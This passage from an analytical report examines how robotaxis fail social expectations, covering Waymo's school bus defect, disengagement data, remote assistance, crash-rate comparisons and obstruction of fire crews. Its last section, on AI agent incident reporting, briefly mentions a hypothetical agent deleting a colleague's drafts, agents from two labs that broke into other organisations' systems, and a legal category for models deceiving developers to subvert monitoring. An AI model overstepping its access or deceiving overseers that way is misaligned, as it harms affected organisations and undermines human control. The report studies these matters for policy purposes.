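Engineers can most directly make a car meet an expectation by writing it into the planning software. Waymo's fix did this by ranking staying stopped for a school bus with active signals above getting out of another vehicle's way. That should have prevented the 12 cases linked to the defect. It could not have prevented the one on January 12, because the rule applies only when the software treats the signals as active, and the assistant had told it they were not.

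A broader rule could require the car to wait for any stopped school bus until the bus moves or the software confirms that the bus's signals are off. This would probably have stopped both the January car and the Atlanta car. It would also leave robotaxis stuck behind empty buses parked outside a school, sometimes blocking traffic. Waymo's question to its remote assistant was presumably meant to avoid that.

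Written rules are easy to inspect, and a regulator can ask to see them, but each rule has to fit with all the others. The school bus defect arose when a new forecasting method triggered a reasonable rule about not impeding buses at the wrong time.

### Copying the drivers nearby

In 2018, Nicholas Landolfi and Anca Dragan proposed a different approach in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*. They reasoned that when an automated car makes a mistake, the human drivers around it are often behaving correctly. If all of them pull over, the car should probably pull over too, even if its software has not recognised an ambulance. They analysed the method in various traffic scenarios and ran a user study, in which people were surprisingly tolerant of the mistakes such a car might make.

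A simple version would add to the cost formula given near the start a penalty for departing from what nearby drivers are doing, and the penalty would grow with how strongly those drivers agree. This approach can correct either a perception error or a bad decision without anyone having to know which has occurred.

Copying other drivers would probably have helped in the November case, when a Waymo drove through an intersection where every other vehicle had stopped. On January 12 it would have made things worse. Three human drivers had already passed the bus while the Waymo was stopped, so copying them would have meant leaving sooner, without asking anyone. A car pulling out of a driveway, as in Atlanta, may have no other driver to copy.

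Copying nearby drivers meets empirical expectations, but it meets normative expectations only where most drivers obey them. It also depends on those drivers making mistakes independently of one another. In a city with hundreds of Waymos, cars that copied each other could spread a fault through the fleet.

### Learning the norm from data

Developers can also have software infer norms from large amounts of recorded behaviour, instead of from whoever happens to be on the street. One family of methods, called inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from what drivers did to the costs that would explain it. A common version assumes that the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to

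exp(−J(τ))

where J is the cost of the trajectory. The algorithm then adjusts the weights in J until the recorded choices become as probable as possible.

Suppose the recordings show 95% of drivers waiting for a school bus and 5% passing it. Because the ratio is 19 to 1, the algorithm will set the penalty for passing about ln 19, or 2.9 units, above the penalty for waiting. This discourages passing but doesn't rule it out. If the penalty for waiting rises 3 units above its level in the recordings, for instance because the car seems to be holding up a priority vehicle, passing will have the lower penalty. The learned norm is weaker when more drivers in the data pass the bus, so footage from East Oltorf Street that morning would have weakened it.

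Developers can counter this by removing illegal passes from the data or by having people label which behaviour was acceptable. The software would then learn something closer to a normative expectation, though somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable.

A model trained on such data might have prevented the defect cases, since careful drivers don't take a bus's flashing lights as a signal to move. In Atlanta, it might also have done better than a written rule. Drivers who can't see the stop arm still tend to wait when children are getting off, and a model could learn that from examples even if no engineer had thought of it. On January 12, the model would have helped only if it had given more weight to the scene in front of the car than to the assistant's answer.

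A developer can combine these methods, for example by using a learned model for unclear scenes and a fixed rule that forbids passing whenever the software detects an extended stop arm. Any combination would still need testing at each release. The feature behind Waymo's recall had caused no known trouble until Waymo updated another part of the software. Replaying recorded school bus stops through the August release and checking whether the simulated car remained stopped might have exposed the defect before the release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

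## People who step in: disengagements and remote assistance

When a test driver takes the wheel to stop an automated car from blocking a junction, the takeover counts as a disengagement. Until California changed its rules in 2026, companies testing automated vehicles there had to report their disengagements every year. These reports could reveal social failures that never lead to crashes or complaints, because a test driver may take over when the car is about to annoy or confuse someone.

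Each report had fields for the company, the vehicle, the date, whether a driver was present, the type of road, who started the disengagement, and a description of what caused it. Khan and colleagues found that the human driver started 89% of the disengagements in 2022 and 84% in 2023. Many of these drivers were being cautious, since they had been told to take over whenever they had doubts.

The study also lists courtesy to other road users among the general reasons for disengaging, but the form had no box for it. In one scenario from the 2022 reports, a bus was merging in front of the automated car. The test driver may have taken over to prevent a collision or to let the bus in, and only a careful description would show which.

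### What the reported causes could hide

Khan and colleagues read each distinct description by hand, assigned it to one of seven categories, and counted the reports that used it.

| Category | 2022 | 2023 | Share of both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1,534 | 1,980 | 24.0% |
| Planning | 2,345 | 546 | 19.8% |
| System (hardware and software faults) | 954 | 1,580 | 17.3% |
| Perception | 1,694 | 832 | 17.3% |
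| Control | 588 | 1,096 | 11.5% |
| Localisation (maps and position) | 894 | 372 | 8.7% |
| Causes outside the driving system | 142 | 60 | 1.4% |

The counts put planning slightly below the 21% in the study's own summary.

The planning category is the most obvious place to look for unmet expectations. It includes 1,076 reports of the car failing to yield to another road user, which would usually break a normative expectation, though in some cases the car may not have detected them. Another 1,292 reports are labeled "motion planning issue", which could cover anything from a dangerous path to an awkward one.

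All 3,514 prediction reports concern a wrong estimate of what another road user would do. The procedure used here would not count such a mistake as a perception error if the car was tracking that road user correctly. The control category could also include some violations of social expectations, since 330 of its reports concern braking problems and a driver behind may not expect a sharp stop. Causes outside the driving system are ambiguous too. In 2022 they included 72 reports of other road users "behaving poorly", but a driver who cuts in front of a hesitant car may be reacting to the hesitation.

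Khan and colleagues had to drop the most relevant category, communication with other road users, from their initial list of seven automated vehicle functions because the descriptions contained nothing about it. An earlier analysis of the 2021 reports, which they summarise, did have a category for a "counter-intuitive motion plan". Its researchers had found the written reports ambiguous and also watched more than ten hours of road-test video.

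The totals depend heavily on Apple, which filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023 and has since given up its car project. Applying the study's percentages to Apple's totals gives about 3,400 reports attributed to prediction, roughly 97% of all such reports in the table. The finding that prediction is the leading cause therefore mostly reflects Apple's reports.

Apple's reports also shifted from planning to prediction, with planning falling from 32% of them to 8% and prediction rising from 25% to 60%. The software may have improved at planning, or Apple may have started describing similar events differently. Khan and colleagues noticed that, between the two years, companies changed the prompts they gave test drivers for describing disengagements, so the second explanation is at least plausible.

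In Waymo's 163 disengagement reports for 2022, perception accounts for 45% and control for 54%, which leaves almost nothing for prediction or planning. Waymo's cars are unlikely to have made almost no mistakes of those kinds, so the split probably reflects how the company worded its reports and which disengagements it chose to file.

### Taking over out of embarrassment

Interviews can supply some of the motives that the reports leave out. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta by video call about why they switched the systems off. Both systems are Level 2 driver assistance, so the person at the wheel remains the driver.

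Many of their reasons concerned safety, such as a car steering towards oncoming traffic, but some were social. One participant's car signalled an unnecessary lane change, and another driver made room for it. The participant felt like the worst driver on the road and wanted a bumper sticker saying "It's not my fault. I'm so sorry. It's a student driver." Another participant's car would stop for a pedestrian and then move off while the pedestrian was still thanking the driver. A third participant switched the system off near a woman with a dog, thinking the car might make an embarrassingly bad turn, though not expecting it to hit them.

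Participants also took over because they expected other drivers to get angry, particularly when the car crept through a four-way stop. Passengers were another reason to take over. One man's wife had threatened him with divorce papers if he used FSD Beta with her in the car again.

Drivers may take over for social reasons even when the car has done nothing wrong. Some participants complained that after NHTSA intervened, their cars came to a full stop at stop signs instead of rolling through as many local drivers do. A driver who takes over to avoid the full stop meets the empirical expectation that cars will roll through, but breaks the normative expectation that they should stop.

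The study shows that people take over for social reasons, but not how often. It reports only that each reason came up at least five times. The participants were early adopters recruited through online Tesla communities, 91% of them men, and they described their habits from memory. Test drivers may also behave differently from Tesla owners. An owner is visibly responsible for how the car drives, but other people may be less inclined to blame a test driver, who is an employee following instructions in a car that is often covered in sensors.

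Later work has recorded motives more systematically, though for a simpler system. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) had Porsche employees commute for a week with an assistant that controlled only the car's speed. After each takeover, the driver recorded the reason by voice. The final data cover 17 drivers, 165 drives and 3,335 annotated interventions, or about 20 per drive. Drivers most often intervened to suit their personal preferences, for instance to take a curve faster. Those who intervened more often were less satisfied with the system.

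*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most takeovers in an earlier test group, apparently the same one, were voluntary adjustments in situations that did not involve traffic. This suggests that most takeovers have little to do with other people, but the study's design made that result likely. The researchers preferred rural routes, and the assistant could follow the car ahead but not give way to anyone, so drivers who wanted to let someone in had to slow down themselves. The study's main categories also don't separate a driver's own comfort from concern about others.

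When people step in may depend on custom. Tesla users in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) had received little formal guidance on supervising FSD and had learned mostly from other users, including a spouse and people on YouTube. Two owners with identical cars could therefore have very different numbers of disengagements.

### Disengagements per mile

The number of disengagements per mile is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, though people have often used it to rank companies. According to a study that Khan and colleagues summarise, companies testing in California reported 159,840 disengagements over about 3.7 million miles between September 2014 and November 2018. That is more than four per 100 miles, but two companies filed about 92% of the reports.

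Companies had their own definitions of a reportable disengagement. Khan and colleagues note that Waymo, for example, disregarded takeovers when its simulations showed that nothing bad would have happened without them. This is a sensible way to find dangerous errors, but it would also exclude most social failures unless the company counted outcomes such as a confused cyclist or an angry bus driver as bad.

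Companies also choose where to test. Suppose a car needs one takeover per 100 miles in a city and one per 10,000 miles on a freeway. A company that drives 9,000 city miles and 1,000 freeway miles will have about 90 disengagements. With the mileages reversed, it will have about 11, so the same software will look about eight times as good. The mix changes in practice. Ordinary streets accounted for about 60% of disengagements with a recorded location in 2022, but 24% in 2023.

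The score also penalises caution, because a company can improve it by telling test drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which is the opposite of what a regulator should want. And it is no use for cars without a driver, such as the two Waymos that sat through a green light for 50 minutes with nobody on board to disengage them.

California's new system-failure reports don't solve this problem, because the state no longer requires any report when a test driver intervenes out of courtesy while everything is working as designed.

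The timing of a disengagement can also affect crash statistics. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey of Massachusetts has asked NHTSA whether it has evaluated Tesla's use of a five-second window in the company's own FSD safety figures. The federal crash order uses a 30-second window, so a crash ten seconds after the driver took over would fall inside it but outside Tesla's.

### Asking someone elsewhere

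When no driver is on board, remote assistants take over part of the supervisor's job. They give the car advice or confirmation from elsewhere but do not steer it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its assistants do not watch the cars continuously. The software sends a question, an available assistant answers, and the software decides whether to use the answer.

The questions that remote assistants answer range from whether a passenger has left the car dirty to how to get around an obstacle. Companies described them in replies to a Senate inquiry, collected in one document that opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, gave an unusual road closure as an example. A Motional car may stop in a busy pick-up area and propose a plan. An assistant can approve the plan or replace it with two lane changes around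 the blockage. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's requests in 2022 but only about 6% by early 2026, because the cars had become better at going around them.

Many of the questions that cars send to remote assistants are about what other people expect. For example, whether to wait behind a stopped van or pass it depends on whether its driver is about to leave, which a remote assistant may know when the software does not. Unlike a test driver, however, a remote assistant who only answers questions normally can't intervene when the software makes an error it hasn't detected. A car that has classified an emergency scene as ordinary road may never request help.

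In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This can be enough because exchanges usually last only seconds and, according to Waymo's reply, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. But it is enough only if the cars don't all send requests at once, as many did during the San Francisco power cut.

### Senator Markey's inquiry

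On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from his office, presents the results.

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way transmission delay | Can they move the car directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No |
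| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Only to creep onto a road shoulder at 2 mph; never used outside training |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

No federal standard covers any of this, and working conditions differ too. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's work shifts of less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

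Markey's office was most critical of Waymo, the only company with assistants overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. The office argued that these assistants may not know American road rules. Waymo replied that it trains them in local American rules, certifies them for each type of request, and reserves the most complex work, such as dealing with the police after a collision, for staff in the United States.

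A remote assistant's location may matter less than the report implies. The assistant who wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus had no active signals was in Michigan. An American licence is also weak evidence that someone knows a particular city's rules, since a Michigan driver has not taken a test on Texas law. Certifying assistants on the exact question they have to answer, and publishing their error rate, would be more reassuring than a driving licence.

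Delay also matters more for some companies than others. An extra 100 milliseconds makes little difference when an assistant needs several seconds to look at a scene and respond, and the cars have usually stopped or slowed down by then. It matters more for Tesla, whose staff can drive the car themselves, but Tesla gave no figure for its delay.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote assistants step in. Waymo argued that the number of requests is not informative because the software resolves most of them on its own. May Mobility argued that companies' figures are not comparable. The history of disengagements per mile partly supports these objections. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan. That figure would exclude requests the software resolves on its own, and Waymo withheld it as a trade secret.

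Companies also gave little information about mistakes in remote assistance. Motional reported no crash or near miss involving remote assistance. About five weeks after the school bus case, Waymo declined to answer. Zoox and May Mobility pointed to their federal crash reports, which would not include a case like the school bus one.

Every company assured Markey that its software would reject dangerous advice. The school bus case, which his office cites, is a good reason to doubt those assurances. The software can reject advice to drive into a cyclist it has detected, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer when it has requested help with something it could not determine itself.

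Markey then asked NHTSA to investigate. In his letter, he accepts that remote assistants are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). An investigation could also open up the detailed records that companies keep of remote sessions, which are not public. These records would be an unusually good source on unmet expectations because they can show where the software had low confidence, what the remote assistant answered and what the car did next. Few disengagement descriptions contain as much detail.

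### First responders at the wheel

When remote help fails, someone has to go to the car and move it. Motional may send its own field staff. In its reply, Tesla justifies remote driving partly by saying that it avoids waiting for "a first responder or Tesla field representative" to recover the vehicle. Police and firefighters have thus become part of how companies recover their vehicles.

A firefighter who drives a stalled robotaxi out of the road disengages it in the ordinary sense of the word. But California's old disengagement form listed only the automated system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger as possible initiators. The state's new immobilisation reports cover such rescues, but elsewhere the only record may be an entry in a fire department's log.

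## How often it happens, set against crash safety

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. There is much less evidence on how often the cars get in other people's way, because hardly anyone has counted those events consistently or measured how often human drivers do the same.

### Injury crashes per mile

Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a page the company updates regularly, covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. It gives these crash rates per million miles:

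| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Air bag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

Waymo had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same places.

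The Waymo crash data come from the company's reports to NHTSA, and the mileage comes from its own records. The human rates come from police reports and official traffic estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for crashes causing any injury, assuming that 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without that correction, that rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be 74%.

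Waymo's own researchers developed this method. Their latest peer-reviewed paper appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that the paper found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

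The main outside check is the study by Teoh and colleagues, who used crash narratives to judge which events a reasonable person would have reported to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed any case without that agreement. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 64 driverless Waymo crashes met this standard over about 50 million miles. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

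### Criticisms of the comparison

In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes reach the police. If San Francisco police record fewer minor crashes than police in Phoenix, the human crash rate there will look lower than it is.

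The Streetsblog article also objects to the benchmark. It argues that average human driving includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers, so beating it is a modest achievement for a machine that can't get drunk. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on present conditions, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The Swiss Re study partly addresses the objection, because Waymo's insurance claims were still 86% and 90% lower than those for recent car models. But that comparison controls only for the age of the car, so the human drivers in it may still have been drunk, speeding or distracted.

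The IIHS analysis is independent, but both the mileage and the crash narratives come from Waymo. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. Waymo's good results don't show how safe its competitors' vehicles are.

Missing mileage data also makes industry-wide estimates less reliable. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) puts incidents involving injury or property damage at 9.4 per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. The 2025 mileage is extrapolated from Waymo's published milestones and a guess at Waymo's share of all automated driving. In June 2025, NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes, which would have lowered the rate even if the cars had not improved.

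Finally, crash rates leave out most of the events that surprise people. Waymo's page counts an unexpected stop only if a crash follows and something touches the Waymo. An ambulance that scrapes a parked car while squeezing past a stalled robotaxi would not count. Close calls don't count either, though *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found some involving pedestrians and cyclists.

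### Zero events and the rule of three

Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and presents this on its page as a 100% reduction. The true rate is unlikely to be exactly zero, and we can use a simple rule to estimate how high it could be.

If events happen independently at a rate of r per million miles, the probability of seeing none in M million miles is

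e^(−rM)

The probability of seeing no events falls to 5% when rM equals ln 20, or about 3. At any rate above 3/M, at least one event would therefore have occurred more than 95% of the time, so 3/M is a 95% upper limit on the rate, a result called the rule of three.

| City | Miles (millions) | Upper limit per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
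| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the rate is very probably at least 70% below the human one. In Austin, it is probably lower, but only just. Waymo had no such crashes in Atlanta, but its rate there could still be as high as the human one, because average drivers would have had only about two over that distance. Waymo doesn't yet compare fatal crashes separately because they are too rare for its mileage.

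The rule only works if someone would have recorded the event. A city with no record of a robotaxi blocking an ambulance may have had no such cases, or it may have no form for reporting them.

### A rate for interference with fire crews

The most useful public count of obstructions comes from San Francisco in 2023, because an approximate mileage is also available. On August 7, the California Public Utilities Commission held a meeting about robotaxis and first responders. Its *Reporters' Transcript* (2023) records fire chief Jeanine Nicholson saying that her department had 55 written reports of interference so far that year. Cruise said that its cars had driven almost 2.1 million driverless miles in the city from January 1 to July 18, about ten times as many as all other companies combined.

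Together, the companies had therefore driven about 2.3 million miles by July 18. At the same daily pace, they would have reached about 2.5 million by August 7. The 55 reports over that distance work out to about 22 per million miles, or one every 45,000 miles.

A count like this varies by chance even if the underlying rate stays the same. The usual model is the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of k events, when the average is μ, is

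μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

For a count of 55 events, the 95% interval for the average runs from 41.4 to 71.6. With an average of 41.4, the chance of 55 or more events is 2.5%, and with an average of 71.6, the chance of 55 or fewer is also 2.5%. Dividing these limits by 2.5 million miles gives about 17 to 29 reports per million miles.

The interval allows only for chance, and the other sources of error could be larger. Several of them make the estimate too low:

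- It covers only the fire department's written reports, so it misses events that crews didn't write up and those that only the police or transit staff saw. The city had received almost 600 reports of all kinds since driverless cars arrived, which Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, called "likely a fraction" of the total.
- Crews may have ignored early cases. Mission Local (2023) found that the vast majority of the reports dated from May or later. If 45 of the 55 did, the rate from May onwards would be about 40 per million miles.

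Other errors make it too high:

- Waymo said it had driven "hundreds of thousands" of miles with passengers in the city in the first half of the year, and it also drove empty miles. Cruise's estimate of its competitors' mileage may therefore be too low. If Waymo had driven a million miles by August 7, the rate would fall to 17.
- Some reports may concern test cars with a safety driver, whose miles are not in the total.
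- The department's types of interference included near misses and unpredictable driving close to a scene, so the 55 reports are not 55 delayed fire engines.

The timing of the reports could also have affected the count. In June, the department stopped filing these events as "unusual occurrences" and renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", which may have encouraged crews to use it. Crews also knew that regulators would soon vote on expanding the service. SFist's *SF Fire Chief Fumes Over Self-Driving Robotaxis Blocking First Responders* (2023) put the count at 39 in late June, so the weekly rate rose from about 1.6 reports to 2.5 over the next six weeks. More driving, worse driving and more diligent reporting could each explain the increase.

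The Poisson model also assumes that events are independent, which is doubtful when every car runs the same software. Suppose the 55 reports came from 11 separate faults that each caused five. The 95% interval for 11 faults is 5.5 to 19.7, or about 11 to 39 reports per million miles. This range is more than twice as wide as the previous one.

The rate of failures to meet social expectations alone would be lower, because some of the interference came from perception errors. For example, the city asked for better detection of caution tape, cones and wires. But the reports don't contain enough information about what the software detected to estimate what proportion of the interference came from these errors.

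The figure also doesn't describe today's cars, since Cruise, which has closed its robotaxi service, drove most of the miles. At the 2023 rate, Waymo's 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 would have produced about 730 reports, or eight a day. No published count is complete enough to confirm or rule that out.

Press databases are a poor substitute for local logs. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates a rate of 1.67 incidents of all kinds per million miles from the AI Incident Database, about a thirteenth of the San Francisco rate for fire-crew incidents alone. The paper advises caution about this rate because the incidents come from several places but the mileage comes only from California.

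### What the companies counted

At the same meeting, Cruise reported 177 cases between January 1 and July 18 in which staff had to retrieve a stuck car, or about 84 per million miles. By June, the rate had fallen to one per 30,000 miles, or about 33 per million. Cruise attributed 54% of the 177 cases to product issues, such as doors and tablets, and 22% to interference by the public, such as slashed tyres. It searched its records of these cases for keywords and found two that involved first responders. It said crews had been able to get around the car in both cases.

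Waymo's definition came closer to measuring violated expectations. It covered stops that required retrieving the vehicle and that other road users probably would not have expected in that location. Waymo found 58 such stops in six months of passenger trips, four of them with first responders present. Waymo gave no exact mileage, so nobody can calculate a precise rate.

The companies counted six incidents involving first responders, while the fire department counted 55. Waymo left out trips without passengers, which explains part of the gap, but differences in what counts as an incident explain more of it. Julia Friedlander of the city's transit agency said that officials had recently discussed a handful of incidents with the companies, and that none of those incidents had counted as a retrieval or a minimal risk condition. A car that blocks a fire engine for a minute and then drives off would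 not appear in either company's figures.

The companies also measured encounters with emergency services differently. Cruise reported 168,000 encounters with emergency scenes, or one every 12.5 miles, while Waymo reported one encounter with an active emergency vehicle every 100 miles. The different definitions probably explain part of this eightfold difference. Location could too, because Cruise's figure is for San Francisco and Waymo's covers all its driverless miles, including those in Phoenix. The fire department had one report for about every 450 encounters at Waymo's rate, or every 3,600 at Cruise's, so either company could truthfully say that nearly all encounters went well.

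### No human baseline

Human drivers also block ambulances, and California fines drivers $490 for failing to yield to one. But none of the sources discussed here includes a measured rate for human drivers, so the figure of 22 per million miles isn't enough to tell whether robotaxis are better or worse.

A rough calculation shows why the definition would matter. Suppose people drive two billion miles a year on San Francisco's streets. If they interfered with fire crews 22 times per million miles, they would do so 44,000 times a year, or more than once for every four of the roughly 160,000 calls the department answers. That is believable if interference includes being slow to pull over, but not if it means only stopping on a fire hose and refusing to move. Robotaxis may therefore be no worse than people at causing common, brief obstructions but much worse at causing rare ones that are hard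 to clear.

A fair comparison would need the same observer for robotaxis and human drivers. Cameras on fire engines could record every vehicle that delays the engine by more than, say, ten seconds. Researchers would also need to know how many miles robotaxis and people drove on the same streets during the hours the cameras were recording.

### Weighing delays against injuries

Developers have a strong case if the measure is total harm. Waymo estimates that its cars, which drive more than four million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At the 2023 meeting, Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma said that none of the reported incidents had caused an injury. A Cruise representative at a hearing called incidents without harm or a retrieval "nothing burgers", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Robotaxis may start charging fares 24/7 in San Francisco*. The Governors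 Highway Safety Association says in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

Nicholson accepted that the cars could make roads safer, since they don't drive drunk or speed. She objected that an average means little to the person waiting for help. She told the commission that fifty-five reports might not sound like many, but "if it's your family, it's a lot." A fire can double in size in a minute, and heart muscle dies while a patient waits. A citywide rate also doesn't show that most of the incidents happened in the Tenderloin, a poor neighbourhood with the city's highest demand for emergency services.

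Cities also worry about faults that many cars share, like the one that stalled about ten Cruise cars in North Beach. SFCTA (2023) listed power cuts, mobile network failures and software failures as causes of such incidents. The average rate over a year could be low even if a neighbourhood became impassable one evening.

The harm from crashes can be roughly compared with the harm from interfering with crews. Waymo's cars have about 0.20 fewer serious-injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If they also interfered with crews 22 times per million miles, and humans never did, the interference would cancel the benefit only if about one case in 110 led to a death or serious injury.

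Suppose 2% of the delayed calls are so urgent that the delay raises the patient's risk of death or lasting harm by ten percentage points. Then one delayed call in 500 leads to such harm, and the safety benefit is four to five times as large as the harm from delays. If 10% of the calls are that urgent, the benefit and the harm are roughly equal. These percentages are invented, and the calculation combines Waymo's recent crash record with an obstruction rate that mostly reflects Cruise's cars in 2023. Still, it suggests that the developers are probably right about total harm unless delays are much more dangerous than the known cases indicate.

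Better data could settle much of the dispute:

| Disagreement | Data needed |
|---|---|
| How rare obstructions are | Every delay to an emergency vehicle, under one definition, with the miles driven |
| Whether human drivers do better | Footage from emergency vehicles that shows all the traffic in their way |
| Whether one fault causes many events | The date, software version and cause of each event |
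| Whether the delays injure people | Dispatch and arrival times linked to patients' outcomes |

The last would be the hardest to obtain, because hospitals hold the data on outcomes and serious harm from a short delay may be too rare to detect in one city. California's regulators were collecting none of these data in 2023. The City and County of San Francisco complained that neither it nor the commission could evaluate the cars' effects from the documents companies had to file. The state's new immobilisation reports and, from 2028, its statistics on obstructions will help answer the first question but will not cover human drivers.

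Data can't determine how much safety elsewhere makes up for a blocked ambulance. If robotaxis prevent more harm than they cause, that supports having them on the road, but it doesn't justify leaving the fault unfixed. San Francisco asked the commission to require companies to show they could avoid interfering with emergency crews before they expanded, but it did not ask for a ban. Similarly, a human driver who fails to yield to a fire engine owes the $490 fine even after 30 years without a crash.

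## Monitoring AI agents: what carries over from vehicles and what does not

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision by taking actions such as running code or using websites. Agents can also have unmet-expectation failures. For example, an agent asked to tidy a shared folder might identify every file correctly and still delete a colleague's drafts.

Rules for reporting incidents involving AI agents are newer than those for vehicles. Like the federal crash order, most require a report only after certain kinds of harm, so a violation of social expectations that causes no such harm usually leaves no official record.

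### What the current schemes would record

| Scheme | What leads to a report | Would it cover a broken expectation without listed harm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | No |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Probably not, though lawyers dispute the Act's reach |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Only if a model deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe |
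| OpenAI's voluntary scheme | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's staff flag | Yes, if OpenAI finds it and decides to publish |
| AI Incident Database | Public accounts of harm or near harm | Yes, if it nearly caused harm and someone wrote about it |

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires companies that provide "high-risk" systems to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone died and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. A company may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate the incident and inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later analysis of the causes.

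The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deleted drafts would not count. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), one aim of the reporting duty is to detect risks early. Requiring serious harm works against that aim, because a failure often happens harmlessly before it causes harm.

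Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan as high-risk uses, so the high-risk rules would cover an agent that screens applicants but not most agents that write code or look things up. These rules also have little effect yet. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation has moved the compliance deadline for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU has only gained time.

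Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) mentions that developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable models) have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The office gained the power to enforce this duty on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

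An early test of these powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into other organisations' systems. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) was the first to report the incidents. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), and *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that OpenAI reported more than it had to. In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The reports the Commission receives probably don't include a count, since it had to ask for one.

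California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth doesn't require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that misled a customer or exceeded its user's instructions would rarely meet those conditions. Members of the public can also report incidents. The state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

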